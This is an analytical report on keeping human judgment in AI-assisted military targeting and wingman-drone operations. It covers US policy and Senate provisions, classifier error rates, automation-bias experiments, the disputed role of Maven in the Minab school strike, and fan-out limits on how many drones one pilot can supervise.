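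The flights show that a permission step can work in the air alongside learned software. They are much weaker evidence that pilots will use it well. Judging that would require data on how long pilots took to answer and how often they correctly refused, which Aerospace America's account of the panel does not include. The pilots also knew that no real missile was involved.

### New rules from Congress and the Pentagon

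In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a policy requiring companies to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models by the Pentagon. Anthropic, an AI company, refused to remove contract terms that kept its models out of fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon then took coercive measures against the company, and links growing interest among senators to unease about these changes. The dispute shows why definitions matter outside the Pentagon, since the directive has no category called "fully autonomous".

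The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence act on 10 June. The draft is not hostile to the technology and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of it. It would write the directive's review process into law, so that a future defense secretary could not simply drop it, and add requirements for the weapons:

- Operators must be able to supervise them and to intervene in or terminate what they are doing.
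- Fail-safe mechanisms must allow manual control.
- Controllers must receive adequate monitoring data.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The Pentagon would also have to set up a repository of incidents, covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

For wingman drones, the records may be the most valuable of these. In the friendly-fire case, investigators would need to know which contacts the drone had followed, which one the pilot selected, and what the pilot saw at the time. They could then usually tell whether a person or a program chose the target. The "logic" of a learned program is harder to record, because the log may contain all its calculations and a person may still learn little from them. The repository would help with faults that cause no harm. If a drone requests permission to attack a friendly aircraft and is refused, the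 same fault might recur in another squadron unless someone has a duty to report it.

The requirements for supervision and manual control fit these drones less well. Supervision and termination both depend on the link, so the law would have to specify what a drone should do without one. Taking manual control of a jet in combat over a delayed link could be more dangerous than ordering it to hold fire and return to base, so a power to cancel the attack would be more useful than manual control.

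Even the longer Senate bill repeats the demand for human judgment without spelling out what it means, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The bill also gives much of the testing work to the Pentagon's independent test office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two thirds. A cut that large could leave the office without enough people to apply a demanding test standard.

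The House committee's version, approved five days earlier, would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave it more freedom over the details. Liang judged in the summer that it was uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate provisions. It is unconfirmed whether the final defence act includes them, and they have no legal force unless enacted.

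Specialists disagree about how far the definitions should change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that the decision to use lethal force is moving into software that commands many drones or munitions, although people still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a munition. That software combines sensor reports, assigns targets and can determine when to strike. Since the directive defines autonomy by function, Bondar and Mande would extend the term "autonomous weapon" to any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is in a munition or directs a whole force.

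Suppose a program at a command centre picks an enemy aircraft and orders a wingman drone to attack it. The drone's maker can say that the drone only attacks targets it is given, and the program's maker can say that the program is not a weapon. If each office reviews only its own part of the system, all of them could miss that the system as a whole attacks autonomously.

Closing this gap may not require a new definition. The Pentagon's general definition of a weapon system already includes the equipment a weapon needs to work, and a command program that picks the drone's targets can reasonably count as part of that system. Since an operator must be a person, the drone and the program together would be an autonomous weapon under the 2023 text. Tan's position that the definitions need an update rather than an overhaul fits this case better.

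Bondar and Mande also go beyond their own definition when they write that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill or destruction. That could include software that only recommends targets for a person to approve, or perhaps even software that schedules fuel deliveries. Reviewing all of it would overwhelm the few officials who approve autonomous weapons. A narrower update could state that software that assigns targets is part of the weapon, and that an operator's approval covers only aircraft the operator could identify at the time, individually or as members of one discrete group.

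## When software recommends the target

A drone stays in the semi-autonomous category if a pilot selects every target, but the pilot can still depend on software for almost everything known about those targets. Beyond visual range, software estimates each aircraft's position, identity and threat level before the pilot chooses, and may also propose a missile to use against it.

### Decision support

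Decision support is software that identifies, ranks or recommends targets or actions for a person to approve. These systems date from the 1970s. At first, programmers wrote their rules by hand as decision trees, and newer versions learn patterns from data, according to Wood and colleagues.

Decision support leads to no attack if the pilot ignores it, whereas an autonomous weapon can attack without the pilot acting. Both can use the same classifier code. A classifier that labels a contact "hostile" is decision support if the pilot must then decide whether to fire, but it is part of an autonomous weapon if the label triggers the missile release. An inspector who tested only the classifier could not tell which it was.

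Directive 3000.09 requires senior review of autonomous weapons but not of software that only makes recommendations. The House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this extension a "big change".

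### From radar contact to recommendation

Suppose a fighter and two armed drones are patrolling off a coast, and their radars pick up a dozen contacts. Several of these may be the same aircraft, so the software merges contacts whose positions, speeds and headings match closely enough. If the tolerance is too tight, one aircraft appears on the screen as two. If it is too loose, an airliner and a bomber flying 2 kilometres apart can be merged into a single track, with the airliner labelled as a bomber.

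The software classifies each track by weighing evidence such as transponder replies, radar emissions, speed and route. A valid reply from a military transponder is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because transponders fail and civil aircraft do not carry the military codes.

The software then ranks the threats. At 900 kilometres an hour, a hostile fighter 75 kilometres away will arrive in five minutes and a bomber 300 kilometres away in twenty, so ranking by arrival time puts the fighter first. But if the bomber carries missiles with a range of 250 kilometres, it can fire in just over three minutes. Getting the order right therefore depends on an assumption about the bomber's missiles, and the pilot may never see that assumption.

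Finally, the software pairs weapons with targets. With one missile for each target, it looks for the pairing with the highest total of

value of the target × probability of a hit

Suppose drone A has an 80% chance of hitting the bomber and a 70% chance of hitting the fighter, while drone B has a 70% chance of hitting the bomber and a 20% chance of hitting the fighter. Taking the best single shot first sends A after the bomber and B after the fighter, for an expected 1.0 hits. Swapping their targets raises that to 1.4. Software is useful here because the number of possible pairings grows quickly. Ten missiles can be assigned to ten targets, one per target, in more than 3.6 million ways.

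The swap is better only if the targets are of similar value. If planners count the bomber as worth more than five fighters, the original pairing is better. The recommendation can therefore change because of a number someone entered weeks earlier, and the calculation includes civilians on the ground only if planners add a term for them.

Engineers working on Europe's Future Combat Air System (FCAS) examined similar functions in a white paper, FCAS Forum's *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (2021). The paper, linked to a German forum led by Airbus and the research organisation Fraunhofer, is described as an initial assessment of eight operational uses. These include situational awareness, target identification, threat assessment and mission planning, which cover most of the steps above.

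The engineers applied a European Union checklist for trustworthy AI, with 131 questions in seven categories, according to FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility, Minutes of the Meeting*. Some of the questions are useful, such as whether users might rely on a system too much. But the checklist was written for civilian AI, so it has no questions about distinction or proportionality. The minutes also raise the harder problem of how to delegate decisions to a technical system in a faster decision cycle and still observe the rules of engagement. The answer depends on how often the software is wrong and whether anyone would notice.

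### Why half the warnings can be wrong

Suppose 1,000 aircraft pass through an area and 20 of them are hostile. A classifier that flags 95% of the hostile aircraft and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 19 hostile aircraft and about 20 others. About half of its 39 flags would be wrong, even though it would have labelled 98% of all the aircraft correctly.

The mistake to avoid is reading "95%" as the chance that a flagged aircraft is hostile. It is the chance that a hostile aircraft gets a flag. The pilot needs the odds in the other direction:

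odds that a flagged aircraft is hostile = (hostile aircraft ÷ other aircraft) × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

If 20 of 1,000 objects are targets, and a classifier flags 95% of the targets and 2% of the other objects, the odds that a flagged object is a target are (20 ÷ 980) × (0.95 ÷ 0.02), or about 0.97 to 1, slightly worse than even. The same classifier gives very different odds when the share of targets in the traffic changes.

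| Hostile aircraft among 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | About 2 | 20 | 9% |
| 20 | 19 | About 20 | 49% |
| 200 | 190 | 16 | 92% |

To judge how far to trust the software when it flags an aircraft as hostile, a pilot has to know roughly how common hostile aircraft are in that area at that hour. A flag deserves far more trust in the middle of a large raid than on a quiet patrol near an airline route. Crews who learn to trust a classifier in exercises full of enemy aircraft could trust it far too much on a tense peacetime patrol.

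The pilot also needs error rates for the conditions of the day. If haze, jamming or an unfamiliar aircraft type doubled the false-alarm rate to 4%, two thirds of the flags would be wrong. Real performance can fall much further. According to Military Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven, the US military's main targeting software, was about 60% accurate, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions. Maven has probably improved since, but test results from clear weather would still be a poor guide to its accuracy in a snowstorm.

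A second source of evidence helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the classifier's. Suppose a second check confirms 90% of hostile aircraft and wrongly confirms 5% of others. Of the 39 flagged aircraft, it would confirm about 17 hostile ones and one other, so about 95% of the remaining flags would be correct. However, the system would now miss three of the 20 hostile aircraft. If the second check only runs another program on the same radar track, it may repeat the same 20 mistakes and make the pilot more confident without good reason.

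Someone also has to choose how much evidence the software needs before it flags an aircraft as hostile. A lower threshold catches more enemies but endangers more airliners. This is a command decision, even when it looks like a software setting. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) similarly say that the use of Lavender, an Israeli system that generated targets in Gaza, reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted.

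### The DASH trials

The US Air Force has tested decision support for battle managers in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The task in the second trial, in 2025, was to work out detailed options for striking a set of targets, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*.

The software responded in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams of people working without it, with similar accuracy, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and the Air Force says a single change to the algorithm would have raised that above 90%.

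Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. At 70% validity, 90 of those would not work, and a battle manager who spent ten seconds on each of the 300 would need 50 minutes to review them. In practice the software would have to show only its highest-ranked options, so the ranking would matter more than the number of options.

The press release said the trial "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* points out that General Robert Claude was more careful at a conference days later. He said the software had produced plans about 400 times faster than people but that not all of them were viable.

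The results of the third trial were better. According to the U.S. Air Force, the best software produced plans that were 97% viable, whereas people took about 19 minutes and only 48% of their options were viable. This comparison favors the software because it sets the best program against typical human performance. Breaking Defense (2026) reported more cautiously that "at least one" algorithm had made fewer errors than the people did. People may also have scored so low because the task was unfamiliar or the time was short. Still, the gap is so wide that the best software probably had a real advantage at this task.

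The published results omit the most important measure for human control, how often people accepted a plan that would have failed. They also cover only the quality of plans for attacking targets, not whether the targets were correctly identified, so a plan with enough fuel, the right missile and a safe route could still be aimed at an airliner.

### Experiments on trusting software

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead to errors of commission, such as firing at an aircraft that the software wrongly labels hostile, or errors of omission, such as ignoring a bomber because no warning appeared. It contributed to attacks by Patriot missile batteries on friendly aircraft in 2003.

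People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, which is called algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overrode it.

Horowitz and Kahn tested both tendencies in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final version 2024), a study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify a pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as its tail and wings. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either well tested or still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong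 at random. Each participant judged ten aircraft, and in some rounds received no advice.

Reliance on the AI rose and then fell with people's knowledge of the technology. Those with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after its advice, compared with 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The evidence for automation bias is weaker, because changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. Participants had averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, so following a well-tested adviser would have been reasonable.

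In a follow-up in May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They focused on the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a visual guide. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group, counting trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model and estimated the rate at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

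Military training may explain the difference. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The researchers also surveyed the public three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI tools.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates distrust. The number of trials matches the number of easy rounds in which people received AI advice, so the count seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change.

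Pilots may do worse than the cadets. In the experiment, people committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a pilot usually sees the software's label first and has no earlier judgement to defend. The cadets could also look at a picture of the aircraft. Even at the cadets' rate, pilots would accept one or two of the 20 false flags in the earlier example. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, so it cannot show how many pilots would overlook the one hostile aircraft that the classifier missed.

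More accurate software would not necessarily solve the problem. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people check automation less when it is nearly always right. Suppose software wrongly flags 20 targets and pilots catch 80% of these errors, missing four. If better software halves the errors to ten but pilots check less carefully and catch only half, they miss five.

### The school in Minab

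On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in south-eastern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles had killed 157 people, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). By late October the Pentagon had not published its own investigation.

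The building had once been part of a military base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By 2016 a fence separated it from the base, and satellite images showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. But the Defense Intelligence Agency still coded it as a military target in the data it passed to Central Command, the headquarters running the war, people briefed on the investigation told The New York Times (2026). An analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but others missed the note because the military's systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder.

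The US military openly used AI to choose targets in this war. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said Maven helped identify the most important targets and select weapons for them. Airwars notes that Central Command had first acknowledged AI help with particular strikes two years earlier, in Iraq and Syria. The dispute is about what Maven did in the case of the school.

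In March, former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans for the strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They said the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that analysts had built up over decades. Reviewers should have checked it again in the last day or two before the strike, but their outdated information gave them little reason to doubt it. AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets.

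In October, Bloomberg reported that the software had played a larger role. People involved in the internal review said that Maven had included the site among its recommendations for the first day and that some staff at Central Command had trusted those recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that software had ordered the attack. Specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts.

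| Claim | Basis | How firm it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The United States hit the school | UN mission; preliminary US findings reported in the press | Well supported, though the Pentagon has not published its findings |
| Old records still listed the building as military | People briefed on the investigation, in several outlets | Well supported |
| Maven helped choose targets in the campaign | US officials, openly | Established |
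| Maven recommended the school site | Unnamed people involved in the review | Alleged |
| Staff trusted Maven too much | Unnamed people involved in the review | Alleged |
| Software launched the attack without human approval | None in these reports | Unsupported |

The role of Claude, the Anthropic language model built into Maven, is also unclear. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times reported that it does not directly create targets. Albergotti writes that it scans and summarises documents. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran.

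The March and October accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People could have entered the wrong label years ago, and Maven could then have moved the site from a long list to a short one without anyone checking the label again. In that case people made the error, but the software may have made the target look freshly vetted. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it could have compared satellite images or found the school online. That may be true of software set up to look for such changes, but software that draws on a target database will repeat the database's errors.

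Blaming the software would not legally excuse the attackers. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, whoever or whatever proposed the target. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, legal scholars argue that gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of the intent or recklessness that a war crime requires.

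A wingman drone sent to attack a ground site would depend on the same kind of records. Its camera might show a playground in time to stop the attack, but the pilot or the software would have to be checking for signs that the record is wrong, not just locating the building at the given coordinates. Labels on aircraft go out of date much faster, because tracks can merge within minutes.

### When approval is a decision

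Officials often answer worries about AI targeting by saying that a person makes the final decision. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision in the Minab strike. Even if he is right, this shows only that somebody approved it. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control as AI shortens the time people have to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

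Approving a target counts as a decision about it if the person would probably have refused a wrong target. A pilot who accepts all 39 flags in the earlier example fails this test, because they would have accepted any other aircraft the software flagged.

If nobody in the chain has examined a target, a commander who approves the attack has decided only to trust the process. Commanders have always approved attacks on the word of others. A general who signs a strike order rarely studies the photographs, and we still say that the general decided, but the general can question analysts who have examined the target and answer for their work. Trusting the process can be reasonable when testers have measured the software's error rate in similar conditions and a mistake would harm few people. But officials should not describe this as judging that a particular aircraft is an enemy.

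**Time** is the easiest condition to measure. If one officer had to approve 1,000 targets in 24 hours, each target would get about 86 seconds. Twenty officers working without a break could give each almost half an hour. The time available per target therefore depends as much on the number of reviewers as on the speed of the software, and the software is partly meant to reduce the number of people needed. Kahn and colleagues cite an American unit in which 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. Software surely does some of those people's work better, but others among them might have noticed a school in the target area.

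In air combat a pilot may have only seconds to judge a recommended target, and even less time if recommendations from several drones arrive at once. If that leaves no time to judge, the commander made the real decision earlier, when setting the drone's limits, and investigators should examine that choice.

Extra time is of little use without evidence to check. Members of both parties introduced a bill in the House in July that would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The idea is sound, but the wording could still allow a check against a faulty source. In Minab, people had produced the outdated database entry, so a commander could have "verified" Maven's recommendation against the same incorrect record. A better rule would require recent evidence that does not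 share the recommendation's likely errors. If radar flagged an aircraft, that evidence might be a flight plan or a camera image.

The approver must also have a real option to refuse. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has asked Congress to ensure that no operator is reduced to "rubber-stamping" a machine's recommendations. Small design details can push people toward doing that. If accepting takes one tap and refusing requires a written explanation, tired people will accept. Refusing is also hard if the pilot has no other way to deal with the threat, since a wrong refusal might let a bomber through. The software could help by offering to keep tracking the aircraft or send a drone closer for a better look.

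A low refusal rate may mean that the software's recommendations are good, or that pilots approve them without real scrutiny. Air forces could find out which by planting errors in exercises, for example by having the software flag a simulated airliner as hostile, and counting how many pilots refuse. They would need many trials, because a pilot who correctly refuses 20 planted errors out of 20 could still have a true failure rate as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. To show a rate below 1%, a squadron would need about 300 planted errors with no wrong approvals.

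## How many drones one person can supervise

A pilot who rejects every planted error in an exercise could still miss a real one in combat if three other drones need attention at the same moment. Supervising a drone means monitoring it and being able to notice a problem, understand it and intervene in time. If a drone is closing on an airliner that its software has labelled a bomber, the pilot has to see the label, realise that it is wrong and cancel the attack before the missile is launched. A pilot who sees the label at once but takes two minutes to doubt it is not supervising the drone, because the missile could be launched in that time.

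### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers use the term *fan-out* for the number of machines one person can supervise at an acceptable standard. In the simplest model, fan-out depends on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance drops below the standard. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up to standard, including the time to work out what is wrong.

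Suppose a drone can patrol alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of a pilot's attention. In those 60 seconds the pilot can deal with four other drones, at 15 seconds each, and return to the first just as it needs help again. The pilot can therefore supervise five drones:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5

Researchers still estimate fleet sizes this way. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of an interface for inspection drones, uses the same two quantities as *Fan-out*, an early paper by Olsen and Wood on controlling several robots: interaction time and "activity time", the average interval between the times a drone needs attention. In trial runs, replanning a route took a person about 51 seconds, manual control about 38 and a take-off after charging about 5, and each drone needed attention roughly every 263 seconds. Those figures allow about nine to twelve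 drones per person. But inspection drones don't face jamming or enemy fire, so a fighter pilot should expect to manage far fewer.

Drones also have to wait for help, either because the person is busy with another one or because the person has not noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add waiting time to the time each interaction takes. If each drone in the example waits 15 seconds before the pilot attends to it, the answer falls from five to three:

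fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1 = 60 ÷ (15 + 15) + 1 = 3

In one experiment, 12 people, most of them cadets or officers, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air-defence targets. In the busier of two scenarios, accounting for the time drones spent waiting for attention lowered the predicted number that one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. Most of the waiting came from problems that people had not noticed. For example, some people forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a dangerous area.

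Capacity fell by 36% even in the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired the weapons unless the person objected within 30 seconds. A less automated version warned people of busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes, but they became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. The second result still matters for cockpit design, because a tool meant to reduce a pilot's workload can itself take up the pilot's attention.

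### What the formula leaves out

The basic formula assumes that drones need attention one at a time. If five drones each need attention a fifth of the time, but at random, two or more will need it at once about a quarter of the time. With three drones, this falls to about a tenth of the time.

It also assumes that the person has nothing else to do. Five drones that each need 15 seconds in every 75 take up all of a pilot's time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. That limit would allow three drones, or only one if the pilot spends half the time flying and fighting in their own jet.

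The model treats the drones as identical and independent, but wingman drones will often depend on each other. If a drone that is jamming an enemy radar fails, the three flying behind it may all need new orders within seconds. Neglect time also varies. A drone that can patrol alone for ten minutes over a quiet sea might need help after 20 seconds when a missile is coming towards it, so a pilot's fan-out will usually be lowest in heavy fighting.

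Another weakness is that people have to guess how long a machine can manage alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) splits neglect time into how long a robot can actually work unaided and how long the person thinks it can. The robot's actual ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and people fall further below that limit the less accurate their estimate is. In the team's study, the two most common older models both overestimated how many robots people handled.

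For armed drones, the most serious omission from the fan-out calculation is the quality of the person's decisions. Cutting the interaction time from 15 seconds to 5 raises the fan-out from 5 to 13. A clearer display could save that time, but so would approving every request without looking at the evidence. Fan-out is therefore a useful measure for these drones only if the "acceptable standard" includes refusing wrong targets.

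### Four approvals in 148 seconds

Air combat sets a separate time limit. Two aircraft flying towards each other, each at about 970 kilometres an hour, close the distance by about 540 metres every second. If they start 80 kilometres apart, they meet in about 148 seconds.

Suppose a pilot has four drones, and each asks permission to fire at a different aircraft in an approaching group.

| Time for each approval | Time for all four | Share of the 148 seconds | Distance closed meanwhile |
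| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 seconds | 20 seconds | 14% | 11 km |
| 10 seconds | 40 seconds | 27% | 22 km |
| 15 seconds | 60 seconds | 41% | 32 km |
| 15 seconds, after 15 seconds to notice each request | 120 seconds | 81% | 65 km |

The real limit is tighter, because a pilot wants to finish deciding before the aircraft meet. If the pilot must make every decision while the two sides are at least 30 kilometres apart, there are 93 seconds available, and four 15-second approvals take up about two thirds of that time. The fourth drone's request also waits 45 seconds before the pilot looks at it. By then the aircraft are 24 kilometres closer, and the information behind the request may be out of date.

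Four drones are hard to manage here because all four requests arrive together and have a deadline, even though the basic formula gave a fan-out of five for drones that need 15 seconds of attention each.

The pilot could save time by approving the four aircraft as one named group, making one 15-second decision instead of four. US policy still counts this as selecting the targets. Group approval is reasonable if the evidence is equally good for all four aircraft. But if one of them is a friendly fighter on its way home, the pilot is less likely to notice it among three enemy aircraft than if the pilot had reviewed each aircraft separately.

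### Tests with fighter pilots

The US Air Force has begun to study this problem in flight. According to Aerospace America, it flew the F-15E and F-16 with XQ-58 drones at Eglin mainly to find out how much work it is for pilots to manage autonomous aircraft as well as their own, and how well they keep track of events.

Each pilot directed two drones in flights the U.S. Air Force announced in 2025, so that number is practical in a planned exercise. Aerospace America's account gives no workload scores or error counts, so how close the pilots came to their limits is unclear. The F-15E has a second seat for a weapons officer, who can share the work, but the F-22, which the Air Force will pair with its drones first, has only one seat.

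More detailed results come from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, which has a fighter simulator. Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte (2021), in *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation*, tested eight experienced German aircrew from the Eurofighter and the Tornado. In one experiment, the aircrew flew with three armed drones and compared two ways of giving orders. They either fitted each task into the plan by hand or had planning software do this and warn them of conflicts.

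The software saved less than a second per order on average, after the researchers excluded orders that took longer than 20 seconds. Its main advantage was in finding and correcting errors, which took people about 180 seconds in a plan made by hand and about 20 seconds with the software. These averages are uncertain because there were only five errors in all. Even so, spending three minutes on an error would take longer than the whole 148-second approach.

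In a second experiment, the same eight people each flew six full missions, some with swarms as well as individual drones. All completed the missions and none felt overwhelmed. They had the autopilot on more than 70% of the time, which freed them to follow the battle. The researchers still concluded that giving orders might take too long in time-critical situations.

*Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit* (Dudek, 2025), a doctoral thesis from the same university, measured how long an order takes under pressure. Eight German fighter pilots each directed three simulated drones in 12 short missions. Enemy vehicles appeared at ever shorter intervals and headed for a river. The pilots had to destroy tanks and amphibious vehicles before they crossed, but leave Humvees (light military vehicles) alone. They gave orders by touchscreen, by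 voice, or by looking at a target and pressing a button.

The median order took 8.9 to 10.4 seconds, depending on the method. Four orders at that speed would take about a quarter of the 148 seconds. The pilots hit an average of 82% to 86% of the valid targets, again depending on the method. They also attacked 18 of the 576 Humvees, or about 3%. Six of those attacks came in the pilots' first missions, when some may have forgotten their instructions.

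Those order times would probably be longer in a real fight. The pilots' own jet flew itself in a holding pattern, and telling a tank from a Humvee on a map is easier than judging whether a distant aircraft is an enemy. In some missions the pilots also had to answer radio calls. They missed more calls while giving the drones spoken orders, which matters because fighter pilots use the radio constantly.

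The Munich studies suggest that a trained pilot can direct about three drones if the pilot's own aircraft needs little attention. Nobody has published a test of whether a pilot could do this while dodging missiles.

### Ratios from 3:1 to 8:1

Trevithick (2026) reports in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that planners have proposed between three and eight drones per crewed fighter, and that it is unclear how many the US Air Force now expects one person to manage. Penney (2022), in *Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming*, cites industry studies that put six or seven drones with each crewed aircraft. The Air Force's notional 2023 plan assumed only two.

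The fan-out formula can be rearranged to show how long the software would have to operate each drone unaided at these ratios. This is the time the pilot needs to attend to all the other drones.

| Drones per pilot | Time alone, with 15-second interactions | Time alone, with 15 seconds of waiting added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 3 | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 6 | 75 seconds | 150 seconds |
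| 8 | 105 seconds | 210 seconds |

With eight drones and some waiting, each drone would have to fight without help for three and a half minutes, longer than the whole approach in the earlier example. A pilot with eight armed drones could not approve each shot in time, so the drones would have to share approvals, hold their fire or choose targets themselves.

However, a ratio of 8:1 does not have to mean one pilot supervises eight drones. Penney distinguishes drones that follow one flight lead from drones that support the wider mission, and an officer in a radar plane could supervise some of the second kind. In that case, the ratio describes how many aircraft an air force buys and is a poor measure of anyone's workload.

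The right number also depends on the task. Major Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, says in *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026) that a person landing a jet with a joystick can fly one, but that a person could supervise "potentially hundreds" on patrols in fixed areas. He also imagines a fighter pilot who is racing to intercept an enemy and can give the drones a new instruction only once every five minutes. That pilot would have time for one instruction at most before meeting an enemy 80 kilometres away.

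Some evidence supports the high end of that range. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026) cites a DARPA exercise in which one person supervised 100 robots, although that person's estimated workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. The supervisor was also not flying a fighter. The exercise supports the idea that one person can direct a large group as a group, but it is much weaker evidence that one person can check what each member is about to attack.

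Trevithick reports that General Luke Cropsey, the senior military officer in the Air Force's purchasing office, said on 1 December 2026 that operators in general already face a "literally overwhelming" cognitive load. Cropsey warned that adding data from many more sensors could leave pilots "drowning". He wants the pilot's decisions to be as intuitive as using a phone, which is complex inside but simple to operate.

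A phone can hide its complexity because its owner rarely needs to check its work, but a pilot deciding whether to fire does need to check the drone's. A simple red symbol might hide that the drone identified its target from one poor radar return. A better design would keep the screen simple when the evidence is strong and show the pilot more when it is weak, provided the software could tell the difference.

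### How researchers measure trust

A pilot who trusts a drone checks it less often and so has time to supervise more drones. Trust therefore directly affects fan-out, and a pilot can trust a drone too much or too little.

Suppose again that a drone can safely work alone for 60 seconds and needs 15 seconds of attention. A pilot who trusts it too little and returns after 30 seconds can supervise three drones instead of five. A pilot who trusts it too much might leave it for 120 seconds. The formula would then seem to allow nine drones, which looks more efficient until something goes wrong, but each drone would perform below standard for half the time between checks. Automation bias makes this worse, since a pilot who returns may accept the drone's report without checking it.

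DARPA treated trust as a central problem in Air Combat Evolution, the programme behind the X-62A's mock dogfights. According to Penney, the conclusion from both phases was that people must be able to trust the software with complex combat behaviour before it can work under a human commander.

To measure that trust, DARPA had the University of Iowa fit sensors to the cockpit of an L-29, a two-seat jet trainer. A safety pilot in the front seat followed steering cues from software, so the jet flew much as it would have under the software's control. A second pilot sat behind and worked on a separate battle-management task on a screen. Researchers recorded the second pilot's physical responses and eye movements. Time spent on the task suggested trust in the software, and frequent glances outside to check on the jet suggested doubt.

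This method has an advantage over a questionnaire because pilots may say they trust a system but still keep checking it. However, a pilot who has stopped looking outside may be too busy to look rather than trusting the system, so researchers also need to measure workload. *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* (Thompson, 2022) examined how a pilot's workload varied between phases of flight while software flew air combat manoeuvres.

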